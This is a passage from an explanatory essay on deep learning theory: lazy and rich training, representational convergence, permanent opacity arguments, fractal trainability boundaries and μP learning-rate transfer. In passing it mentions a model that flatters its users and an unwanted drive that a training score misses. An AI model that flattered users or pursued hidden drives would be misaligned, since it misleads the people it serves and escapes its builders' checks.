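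In the limit, the network's features, the internal variables it computes from its input, do not change during training. Researchers call such training lazy. It amounts to fitting a linear regression on a fixed set of random features, so theorists can calculate the function the network will learn and predict its error on new examples.

If the network divides the sum by 10,000 instead, the output starts near 0.01. Raising the output by 1 requires every contribution to change by about 1, which is its original size. The neurons then change what they respond to, and researchers call this "rich" training.

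A small experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeated, shows both kinds of training in one network. They trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three, and varied only a multiplier on the output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. A builder who watched only the loss could not have told whether the network was learning features.

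The lazy limit is easier to analyse, but it describes ordinary training poorly. On some tasks with hidden structure, networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than methods with fixed features. Lazy training may still matter in practice, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning an already trained language model comes close to it. Analysis of the rich limit has been more useful to builders because it led to maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for transferring settings from narrow models to wide ones.

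Both limits help only if real networks are close to infinite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. On this hypothesis, adding neurons brings a network closer to the infinite limit, much as a finer grid brings an airflow simulation closer to the true answer. A general benefit of finite size that builders could get in no other way would count against the hypothesis. Imbue's *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a post by a company that supports the research, argues that networks are now wide enough, at around 10,000 neurons per layer, for the approximation to be meaningful.

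Width is only one dimension, though. Theorists have also found two limits for very deep networks. These limits lead to different results in realistic architectures, and theorists do not yet know which is more important. A network with unlimited weights and a fixed dataset can fit every example perfectly, so to explain how the loss depends on a model's size, theorists probably have to let the data and the network grow together.

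### Whether different networks learn the same things

A theory of one network is more useful if other networks learn in the same way, and some evidence suggests they do. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. That year, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text.

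Their main measure is how much the nearest neighbours of the same items overlap between two models. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then found the ten nearest neighbours of each item inside each model. If three of a picture's ten neighbours correspond to neighbours of its caption, the pair scores 0.3. The average score was higher for better language models.

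Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that larger models can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures give wider networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. For 204 pairs of models, Gröger's team shuffled the captions to measure the scores that chance alone would produce, and counted only similarity above that level.

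One measure they corrected in this way compares the similarities between all the items at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but that there is little evidence for a shared overall geometry.

However, neighbours in a small collection need not be very similar. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest to a particular car may be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million pictures, and the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language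 model. Agreement between two vision models stayed stable as the collection grew. Agreement between the vision and language models also persisted when the test compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, a much broader neighbourhood. This suggests that the vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected to the contrast drawn by Gröger and colleagues. The neighbour test measures which items belong together, while the tests of overall geometry also depend on how far apart they are. You, Jang and colleagues therefore linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network and compared only which items were linked. Agreement between models on these links also rose with model size, but the rise flattened out when the distances had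 to match as well.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, then found faults in several of these arguments. In the test by You and colleagues, about 88 per cent of the links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeated the neighbour test. Shi, Han and colleagues also traced the lost trend in overall geometry to picking the best pair of layers and then correcting for chance. In one family of language models, this correction changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They concluded that convergence on a shared geometry remains an open question.

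So far there is good evidence that vision and language models group things in broadly similar ways, but no settled evidence that they agree on the details. This helps learning mechanics somewhat, because a theory of aggregates can start from broad similarities. It is less useful to a builder who wants to know whether a data mixture that improved one model's arithmetic will do the same for another.

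### The precedents of steam engines and aeroplanes

Simon and colleagues also argue from history. Steam engines prompted the development of thermodynamics, and aeroplanes helped prompt aerodynamic theory, which then led to better aircraft. LeCun used the same two examples in 2017 to defend building things before anyone can explain them. The examples fit both arguments, so we should look at what theory did for engineers in each case, and when.

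Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented his improved design in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines only in 1824, and thermodynamics took shape around 1850. Its most useful result for engineers was that no heat engine can turn more than a fraction $1 - T_c/T_h$ of its heat into work, where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold sides. An engine with steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C can reach at most 26 per cent, however well it is built. With steam at 550°C and the same condenser, the limit is 62 per cent. Engineers learned from this that hotter steam offered gains that better workmanship could not, although they still had to find metals and seals that could withstand it.

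In aviation, theory followed practice more quickly. Before their first powered flight in 1903, the Wright brothers tested about two hundred small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel, because their gliders had not produced the lift that published figures predicted. These tests served the same purpose as proxy runs. Ludwig Prandtl published his theory of wings at the end of the First World War. It let designers calculate how a wing's shape affects its drag, and it explained why long, narrow wings waste less energy. Designers still used wind tunnels, but the theory helped them choose which wings to test.

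In both cases theory came after the first working machines and improved later ones by identifying the quantities that mattered. It reduced trial and error without ending it. If the same happens with neural networks, builders would run fewer, better-chosen experiments, which is roughly what Simon and colleagues hope for.

We can infer little from the precedents about when a theory of training will arrive. If we count from 2012, when the deep learning boom began, Prandtl's fifteen years would put a useful theory at about now, and Carnot's 112 years would put it in the 2120s. People also remember these examples because the theory arrived. Drug companies have long had good theories of chemistry and still test large numbers of compounds to find one that works. Theorists of training are also studying recipes that builders keep replacing, whereas the laws of airflow that Prandtl studied did not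 change.

### Replies to sceptics

Simon and colleagues respond to a common doubt, that able people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. They argue that the successful networks are recent, and that some of the regularities that need explaining appeared only when models became large. They add that more researchers are now working on the problem, many of them from physics and neuroscience, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. They list ten open problems, including why some optimisers work better than others and whether theory could eliminate hyperparameters altogether, and expect that the theory can solve them within the next decade.

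Proponents of this view argue that a theory of one component can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. This is their reply to the objection that the networks solved mathematically so far are far too simple to explain language models. They mention rules for scaling hyperparameters, new optimisers that came partly from theory, and methods for estimating which training examples influenced an output.

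Other sceptics say that what matters is how a model behaves, and that a theory of weights is too remote from behaviour to help. Simon and colleagues accept that it is remote. They compare learning mechanics to physics, research into the internal parts of trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology, and they think the field needs all of these. (They also expect people to remain involved if AI systems take up the theoretical work.)

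This last comparison implies a limit on what the theory could explain. Physics underlies psychology, but physicists can't tell a doctor why a patient is anxious. Similarly, a complete learning mechanics might predict the loss of a training run to three decimal places without explaining why the model flatters its users.

Critics of the paper find it plausible that some theory will emerge, but they doubt that it will be broad or useful enough to justify the paper's confident title. They argue that theorists have so far mostly explained things that practitioners already knew. The main exceptions are the rules for scaling settings with width, and critics point out that builders could have found these by experiment or with a much simpler model. That is true of many engineering rules, and the derivation is still useful because it gives reasons to expect a rule to hold or fail in a new design. But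 the critics' point does weaken the rules as evidence that builders need the whole mathematical programme.

### The missing theory of data

A more serious criticism is that the theory focuses on the wrong part of the system. If sophisticated mathematics about networks and gradients has explained so little about the best language models, the complexity that matters may be mostly in the data.

There are good reasons to take this view seriously. For "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned the training examples perfectly but could not do better than chance on new ones. With real labels, the same architectures and learning rule generalise well. The architecture and learning rule alone therefore cannot explain why networks do well on new examples, and any explanation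 has to include something about the structure of the data.

But data can't be the whole explanation either, because a lookup table that stores every example learns nothing general from even the best dataset. What a network learns depends on how the structure of the data matches the kinds of function that its architecture and training favour. Simon and colleagues similarly reply that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how models learn from it, and they count both as parts of learning mechanics.

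That reply is reasonable as a plan, but the part about data has made much less progress. Researchers know that in many languages a few words are very common and most are rare, with frequencies that follow a simple curve. They also know that images have regularities that recur at different scales, and both images and text seem to consist of parts within parts. Simon and colleagues say it is an open problem which of these facts a predictive theory would need, and whether the answer changes between models or stages of training.

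The solution for the two-layer linear network predicts the order and timing of everything the network learns from the strengths $s$, which a standard calculation on the data provides. Theory still lacks an equivalent calculation for text, code and images, and a theory of data would have to provide one. Without it, theory can help a builder choose a learning rate but offers little help in choosing training data. A team adding Spanish text to its training data can guess that this will help with Portuguese more than with chess, but it cannot yet calculate by how much, and it will probably find out with a proxy run.

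## The view that part of the opacity is permanent

Some researchers think that part of the opacity would remain even if theorists one day supplied the missing account of data, because it comes from how networks learn and not from a shortage of research. If these researchers are right, builders will always have to find out some things by training models.

### Three properties of training

Stein and Raidl made the most systematic argument for this view in June 2026. They treat training as a complex system, a term scientists use for things like ecosystems and ant colonies, in which many interacting parts produce an orderly result without central control. Such systems tend to be sensitive to their starting conditions, have feedback loops between their parts, and behave differently in different surroundings. Stein and Raidl argue that training has all three properties and that each makes it harder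 to understand.

They illustrate sensitivity with the logistic map, a formula that biologists use to model how a population changes from one generation to the next:

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n\,(1 - x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the population in generation $n$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r$ is the growth rate. With $r = 4$, a population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.53049 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.99577. An ecologist whose first count was 2 per cent too low would therefore predict a half-full habitat when it would be almost full.

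Neural networks are sensitive to the rule for drawing their initial weights. Besides the 2015 experiment by He and colleagues, Stein and Raidl cite one from 2010 by Glorot and Bengio, who used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped activation function. Changing only the parameters of the distribution of the initial weights changed the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. This happens because the curve flattens at its ends. Its slope is 1 in the middle but only about 0.01 at an input of 3, so the weights feeding a neuron there get updates about a hundredth of the size. If many neurons start there, training may be very slow or stall.

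The feedback arises because each weight affects the gradient and the gradient affects each weight. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey, where each successful hunt reduces the prey population, making the next hunt harder. They think such loops may be why nobody has a useful formula for the path of every weight in a realistic network. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them, which exposes them to the usual problems of statistics. Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 paper by Herrmann and colleagues, who complain that experimenters favour the results they hope for, mostly measure performance, and work with poorly defined concepts.

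Training also depends on the data, including their order. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easy cases such as squares and circles. How well it did on new shapes depended on whether they started with the easy cases and when they switched to harder ones. In a 2017 experiment by Koh and Liang, a change to one training image, too small for a person to see, flipped the trained network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Nobody could have told by looking at the two datasets that they would produce different networks.

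Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, since removing the properties that cause it would fundamentally change how networks learn. For example, a network insensitive to its data would learn nothing. They suspect it might be "a pipe dream" to look for ways to reduce opacity other than building interpretable algorithms from the start.

### Whether sensitive systems can be understood

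The weak point of this argument is the step from sensitivity to permanent opacity, because people understand some very sensitive systems well. The logistic map is one of them. For $r = 4$ mathematicians have an exact solution:

$$x_n = \sin^2(2^n \theta), \qquad \text{where } \sin^2\theta = x_0$$

The angle doubles in every generation, and so does any error in it. After ten generations the error has grown about a thousandfold, which is why the ecologist's forecast fails. A rough count is not enough to forecast the population in generation 1,000, but mathematicians can still calculate how often the habitat will be crowded in the long run. From almost any starting value, the population is above 0.9 in about 20 per cent of generations.

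Builders are in a better position than the ecologist. According to Stein and Raidl, the strategy for choosing the initial weights matters more than their precise values, and a builder knows the strategy exactly because he chooses it. This let He and colleagues calculate the right variance for their type of network, which was valuable because training was so sensitive to the variance. Theory could also predict the effect of the altered training image, which people could not see coming. Koh and Liang found the alteration by calculating how a change to a training image would shift the network's predictions.

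Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitive training is to a network's exact weights. They copied a network, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness fixed. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. To check that the solutions differed, they moved in a straight line from one set of final weights to the other and found that the loss rose in between, as on a ridge between two valleys. The same alteration made later did not reliably have this effect. The distance between the copies also did not grow exponentially, the way errors in a chaotic system can.

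The sensitivity to exact weights is real, but it matters less to builders than it might seem, because the separated networks reached similar performance. Stein and Raidl give the example of a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof, which a tiny push can send down either side. If the two gutters are at the same height, someone can predict how far the ball will fall without knowing which side it will take. But the difference between the networks matters to a builder who wants to average the weights of two trained models, because the average may be useless if the models are in different valleys of the loss landscape.

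Feedback doesn't rule out a formula either. In the two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved, each layer's weights control how fast the other's change, yet a short equation still gives the learning times. Stein and Raidl themselves note that feedback in a natural system can rule out a formula for the individual parts while one may still exist for coarser quantities. For example, ecologists can describe how predator and prey numbers change without following every hunt. Stein and Raidl suggest that looking for the right level of coarseness might be a promising way to analyse machine learning systems too.

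Theorists have made some progress on a coarse description of training. Stein and Raidl cite a 2025 paper by Cohen and colleagues on how hard it is to analyse the dynamics of realistic networks, but the same paper offers a method that avoids much of the difficulty. At large learning rates, gradient descent bounces from side to side as it moves along a valley of the loss. Cohen and colleagues average out the bouncing and describe the smoother path that remains, which lowers the loss while avoiding sharply curved regions. According to Simon and colleagues, this describes all of training well in realistic networks, for several optimisers, provided every step uses the full dataset. Large training runs use small batches instead, and theorists have extended the description to small batches only in more specialised settings.

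Stein and Raidl consider only supervised learning in feed-forward networks, where signals travel in one direction. They suspect similar arguments apply to other methods. Post-training by reward may be a harder case, because learning from the model's own answers adds another feedback loop. They also leave open whether dependence on data prevents general explanations of training, because they know of no study that has tested whether an explanation still holds when the data change.

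### Knowledge with no short description

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that people understand a network's learning rule and architecture, which fit into fewer than 100 lines of code. But what the network learns is stored in millions of weights, and they doubt that it has any short description.

Proponents of this view compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, although people have long tried to distil the game into books. A few good rules help, but the many left out still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

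Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from other facts. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and a network that matches them has to store a lot of this detail. Researchers had shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, but could not easily get them below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the smaller networks either.

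Lillicrap and Kording's argument challenges the comparison with gases that Simon and colleagues rely on. They argue that temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its molecules are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and have a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth. They therefore doubt that a compact description of the brain could do what the brain does, and they reason about trained networks in much the same way.

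Lillicrap and Kording's claim depends on what counts as a short description. In 2017 DeepMind trained a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, entirely on games it played against itself. In principle, anyone with the rules of Go, the training code and the same random numbers could reproduce its weights. The weights therefore have a short description in the formal sense used in information theory, but it doesn't help anyone understand why the program plays one move rather than another. So the claim has to be about descriptions that a person can use without running the whole computation. Lillicrap and Kording don't claim to have shown that these are impossible. They think people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, and they suggest that researchers could also look for a proof that nobody can.

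Even if they are right, builders may still be able to understand a lot about how models are made. Lillicrap and Kording themselves think that architectures, losses and learning rules give people an understanding they can use to make useful predictions and interventions. No principle generates the numbers in a telephone directory, but a printer can predict its thickness from the number of households and explain how the publisher compiled it. The loss of a training run is like the directory's thickness, since it sums up a lot of detail in one number. Predicting whether the model will give correct advice on Portuguese inheritance law is more like guessing a particular entry.

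### The fractal edge of training

In the one-weight network, training converged below a learning rate of 0.25 and diverged above it. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, studied the same kind of boundary in a network with 272 weights and one hidden layer of 16 neurons. He gave each of the two layers of weights its own learning rate and tried a fine grid of combinations, keeping everything else fixed, including the initial weights. Most runs lasted 500 steps. He mapped the results, colouring each combination blue if training converged and red if it diverged.

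He then zoomed in on the boundary between blue and red, doubling the magnification about fifty times. The boundary was fractal, so new detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude. The same was true in all six versions of the experiment, including those that used other activation functions, trained on small batches, or trained on a single example.

A fractal's dimension measures how intricate it is. It can be found by covering the map with square boxes and counting those the boundary passes through. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the count for a smooth curve, quadruples it for a solid patch, and multiplies it by $2^D$ for a fractal of dimension $D$. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which looks for similar boundaries in the type of network behind language models, reports that the dimensions of Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries ranged from 1.17 to 1.98.

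These numbers determine how much a builder gains from setting the learning rates more precisely. If the builder knows them only to within a width $\varepsilon$, the outcome is uncertain in every box of that width that the boundary crosses. There are about $\varepsilon^{-D}$ such boxes, each with an area of $\varepsilon^2$, so

$$\text{uncertain area} \propto \varepsilon^{\,2-D}$$

If the boundary is smooth, specifying the settings twice as precisely halves the area where the outcome is uncertain. If the boundary has a dimension of 1.55, which Sohl-Dickstein found for one version with small batches, halving that area requires settings nearly five times as precise. At a dimension of 1.98, it requires about $10^{15}$ times the precision, which is close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. In such a region, there is hardly any way to find out whether a run will converge except to run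 it.

However, this applies only near the boundary. One of the six versions was a two-layer linear network, the kind whose learning times Saxe and colleagues calculated for small learning rates. The same type of network can therefore have an exact theory in one range of settings and a fractal boundary in another. Sohl-Dickstein also notes that some stretches of the boundary are not fractal, and that he hand-picked the regions he explored. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) argues that a fractal boundary does not require anything as complicated as a neural network.

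Sohl-Dickstein points out that the best settings usually lie near the edge of instability, so builders can't ignore the boundary entirely. But studies of ordinary settings have found much simpler patterns. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) examined how the final result depends on the hyperparameters in language-model pretraining, fine-tuning and image classification. The relationship is complicated overall but becomes simple near the best settings, and this simple structure already governs the results of a random search after one or two tries. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (2023) also describes relatively smooth landscapes with a plateau of good settings. A builder who stays slightly back from the edge can probably avoid most of the fractal detail with little loss in performance.

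### Grown rather than crafted

The best-known form of this view is that people grow AI systems rather than design them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they write that AIs are code running on computers but are unlike traditional handcrafted software.

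They mainly contrast language models with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also on the book's website, says that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant and roughly what would happen if it changed. Nobody wrote the weights of a language model this way. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* says that gradient descent tends to pick up whatever mechanisms most easily improve the score, whether or not the programmer wanted them. They argue that knowing the learning rule doesn't help much because it is the wrong level of explanation, like using quantum fields instead of gears to explain how a car's differential works.

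Researchers who had no part in the book have said similar things. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared building them to growing a tomato plant from seed. You water it and weed around it, he said, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

In *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably." They point out in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* that people have learned what fire is and how to control it, though nobody may ever be able to predict which splinter of a burning log will become the first floating ember. They are less hopeful about particular language models. The machinery behind one behaviour might occur in a thousand different places, so there may be no description of it that is both short and complete, and ChatGPT might remain hard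 to understand even after decades of study.

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. Yudkowsky and Soares report that researchers who study the insides of networks immediately rejected the claim, and that a partner at the firm later admitted it was untrue.

A better reply is that people can learn to control and predict what they grow. *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026) contrasts the two with cars, whose engineers could explain every part. But in the 1960s breeders spread varieties of wheat with short stems, which could carry heavier ears of grain without falling over. They knew what the short stems would do long before 1999, when biologists made wheat less opaque by identifying the genes responsible and explaining how they worked.

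Deep Blue also sets a higher standard than a builder needs. A builder wants to know what a choice of data or learning rate will do, which doesn't require knowing what every weight means. Preetum Nakkiran, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), doubts that deep learning will ever be interpretable in the strong sense, but he also doubts that it is much more mysterious than other kinds of model. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a builder who can forecast a score may still miss an unwanted drive that the score doesn't measure. That is a strong answer about behaviour, but it has little bearing on choosing a learning rate.

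### Explanations that arrive too late

Even if researchers could eventually explain every method, builders might always be using some that nobody has explained yet, because they keep adopting new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about trained models. They find it hard to see how research into the inner workings of networks could catch up at its current pace, because each new generation is usually much more complex than the last.

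Batch normalisation shows how this can happen with training methods. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it in 2015, and Santurkar and colleagues overturned the original explanation of why it works in 2018. By then, researchers at Google had published the transformer, the architecture that language models would adopt. It used layer normalisation, which averages over the neurons of a single example instead of over a batch, so the next generation of language models did not use the method that the 2018 experiments explained.

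How much builders understand at any time depends on how long components stay in use. Suppose new components enter the standard recipe at a steady rate, each stays for ten years, and researchers need five years to explain one. Builders then understand about half of the components in use. If each component stays for only four years, builders understand none of those in use, although researchers eventually explain every one.

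Some components last much longer than that. Adam dates from 2014 and is still widely used, so theorists have had twelve years to study it. But Simon and colleagues' list of open problems includes why Adam and the newer optimiser Muon consistently beat simpler methods on large language models. Rapid turnover can't be why Adam remains unexplained.

A theory could outlast changes in methods if it explained a whole class of them, including ones nobody has invented yet. Nakkiran wants such a theory and says that one covering only transformers would not be enough. He explains that it is hard to define what the theory should cover. A list of common architectures would be incomplete because new ones keep appearing, and nobody has precisely defined the natural data on which deep learning works.

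## Setting training parameters by calculation instead of search

Theory is most likely to have replaced trial and error in choosing the learning rate. Every training run needs one, a bad value can ruin the run, and theorists have derived how it should change as a network gets wider.

Search is slow because a builder can score a set of hyperparameters only by training a model with it. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, note that even a standard image network on a small dataset takes over two hours to train on a rented cloud machine, and that there is usually no workable formula linking settings to results. Software can choose the trials well. DeepMind used such a program to tune AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but every trial still required running the system. Tuning can matter as much as the choice of model.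 In a 2015 study that Franceschi and colleagues describe, a simple linear classifier of product reviews reached 91.56 per cent accuracy after careful tuning, while two neural networks reached 91.58 and 92.22.

### Why the learning rate falls with width

Take one neuron in a hidden layer of width $n$. It receives $n$ numbers $x_j$, each around 1 in size, multiplies them by its weights $w_j$ and adds up the results to get $h$. Adam divides each slope by a running average of that slope's recent size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, however steep the loss is. The slope for $w_j$ is proportional to $x_j$. A weight with a positive input therefore moves one way and a weight with a negative input moves the other way, and both push $h$ in the same direction. The $n$ small changes add up:

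$$\Delta h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta w_j \, x_j \approx \pm\, \eta \, n$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a width of 256, one step changes $h$ by about 2.56. At a width of 4,096, the same learning rate changes it by about 41, which is far too much for a quantity that should stay around 1. To keep the change at 2.56, the builder has to divide the learning rate by 16, to 0.000625. In general, the learning rate for a hidden layer must fall as $1/n$.

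The typical initial weight needs to shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, since the initial weights are random and their contributions to $h$ partly cancel. Standard practice already scales them this way, but it goes wrong once training starts because the updates' contributions to $h$ add up instead of cancelling.

Maximal update parameterization (μP) applies this reasoning to each part of the network. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each piece of text and doesn't sum across the network's width, so its learning rate stays the same as the network widens. The output layer needs smaller initial weights than usual. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to each other, compares two lists of $d$ numbers by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Designers used to divide this sum by $\sqrt{d}$, which is right when the lists are unrelated. Training makes them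 related, so μP divides by $d$ instead.

### Tuning a small model for a large one

These rules would let a builder tune a narrow network and copy the settings to a wide one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tested this first on a simple network that classified small pictures. Between widths of 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold with standard rules but hardly moved with μP.

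They then tested 256 random combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter version of BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter language model, and used the best one to train the full model. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. BERT-large's test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 using well-tuned published settings. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged.

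Their largest target was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They tuned a model 168 times smaller, with a width of 256, using 7 per cent of the compute needed for the full run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, while a rerun with the original settings reached 2.03. The paper reports two flaws in this comparison. The rerun mistakenly used an older form of attention, and the μP model kept diverging until the team switched to more precise arithmetic, which the rerun did not use. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from the transferred settings.

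A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation gave a cleaner comparison. With the same total computation, the team could try 5 settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide, and they ran each search 25 times. The median result on a standard translation score was 35.00 for tuning the full model and 35.33 for tuning the small one. The gap was wider at the 25th percentile, where the results were 33.62 and 35.27.

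The team still ran hundreds of trials, but on models small enough to make them affordable, and then used the calculation to convert the best settings for larger models. Some settings could not be converted. The right amount of regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its examples, depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data, and μP accounts only for size.

### Depth, training length and batch size

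Builders rarely make a model wider and leave everything else alone. A transformer's layers each add their output to a running total, so a deeper model adds up more contributions, and the question from the width calculation comes back. Let $H_i$ be the running total entering layer $i$, $F$ the computation in that layer, and $m$ the number of times deeper the large model is than the small one. Then

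$$H_{i+1} = H_i + m^{-\alpha} F(H_i)$$

If the layers' contributions were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and $\alpha = 1/2$ would keep the total steady. If they line up, keeping it steady takes $\alpha = 1$. These values give the two infinite-depth limits that theorists have found. *Don't Be Lazy* (Dey et al., 2025) recommends $\alpha = 1$ because the same learning rate then works across depths and every layer can learn features. A builder going from 12 layers to 48 would then divide each layer's contribution by 4 instead of by 2.

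Without such a correction, transfer across depth can fail. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports a test of this on image models. The researchers chose a learning rate on a 12-layer network of width 128, trained on small images, and used it for larger networks on ImageNet. It worked well for wider networks of the same depth but not for a much deeper one, where the steps seemed to be too large. Since the original theory covers only width, this failure also shows that its limits are correctly stated, which is seldom true of a rule of thumb.

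The learning rate also needs to be corrected for training length. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that μP carried the learning rate across widths, but longer runs still did better with smaller values. The best learning rate was inversely proportional to the cube root of training length, so if 0.02 is right for a short run, a run eight times as long would need about 0.01. The final formula combines μP with this cube-root rule, which was fitted to experimental results.

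Theorists have also derived rules for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes. They treat the noise from using a few examples at a time as a random force on the weights, and work out which changes leave its effect the same. According to Simon and colleagues, plain gradient descent on batches follows nearly the same path if the builder doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and takes half as many steps. For Adam, the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large calls for a learning rate twice as high. The builder still has to choose the batch size, because large batches finish sooner and small ones use less computation.

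New architectures keep adding parts that need their own rules. Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, where a component called the router sends each piece of text to only a few parts of the network. The rules in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* lower the experts' learning rate as width grows but leave the router's unchanged, and the derivation assumes a fixed number of experts. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), which studies models that combine transformers with another kind of layer, cites a series of papers that each extend μP to a further architecture or optimiser. Theorists have kept up with practice reasonably well, largely because they can repeat the same argument about what adds up and what cancels for each new part.

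### Why the rule works at practical widths

The derivation of μP assumes an infinitely wide network, a limited number of training steps and a fixed dataset. Real networks are a few thousand neurons wide and train for tens of thousands of steps or more, and builders usually add data as they enlarge the model. Settings tuned on a small model still work on a larger one, and researchers disagree about why.

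In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that the changes to a neuron's weights all push its output in the same direction. They found that this holds only briefly at the start of training. Their language models used batches of about a million pieces of text, far more than the networks' width. The weight change computed from one piece lines up well with that piece's own inputs, but the changes from all the others act on it like random noise, and with a million of them the noise dominates. Wide and narrow networks should then change their weights by the same proportion at each step, whereas μP uses a smaller proportion for the wide one.

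Kosson and colleagues attribute the success of μP to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The weights settle at a size where this shrinking balances the growth from training. After that, the proportional change per step depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the decay coefficient. Builders had already noticed that learning rates transfer best between model sizes if they keep this product constant, raising the decay coefficient whenever μP lowers the learning rate. For a model 16 times wider, they divide the learning rate by 16 and multiply the coefficient by 16, so once the weights settle, the μP reduction no longer affects the proportional change. It matters only early in training, when it works like a gentle warm-up. When Kosson and colleagues replaced the reduction with a stronger warm-up, transfer was often about as good, although the warm-up could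 need its own tuning and training was somewhat less stable at high learning rates.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) give a second explanation in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They compared μP with a standard setup that already divides every learning rate by the width. The two setups differ in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations on transformers between 128 and 2,048 wide. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from not reducing the embedding layer's learning rate as the width grows. This layer doesn't sum over the width, so it doesn't need a lower learning rate in a wider network. When they removed the reduction from the standard setup, it transferred about as well as μP. When they added the reduction to μP, it caused the same instabilities as in the standard setup.

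This result does not undermine the width calculation, since both setups divide the hidden layers' learning rate by $n$. Kalra and Barkeshli call the rest of the package excessive. They also dispute the role of weight decay, because their most stable setups transferred well without any. The two groups agree that the beginning of training matters most. In Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments, the earlier they slowed the embedding layer's training, the more performance suffered. But they trained each configuration only once, on one dataset and with at most about a billion parameters, so their result may not hold for the largest models.

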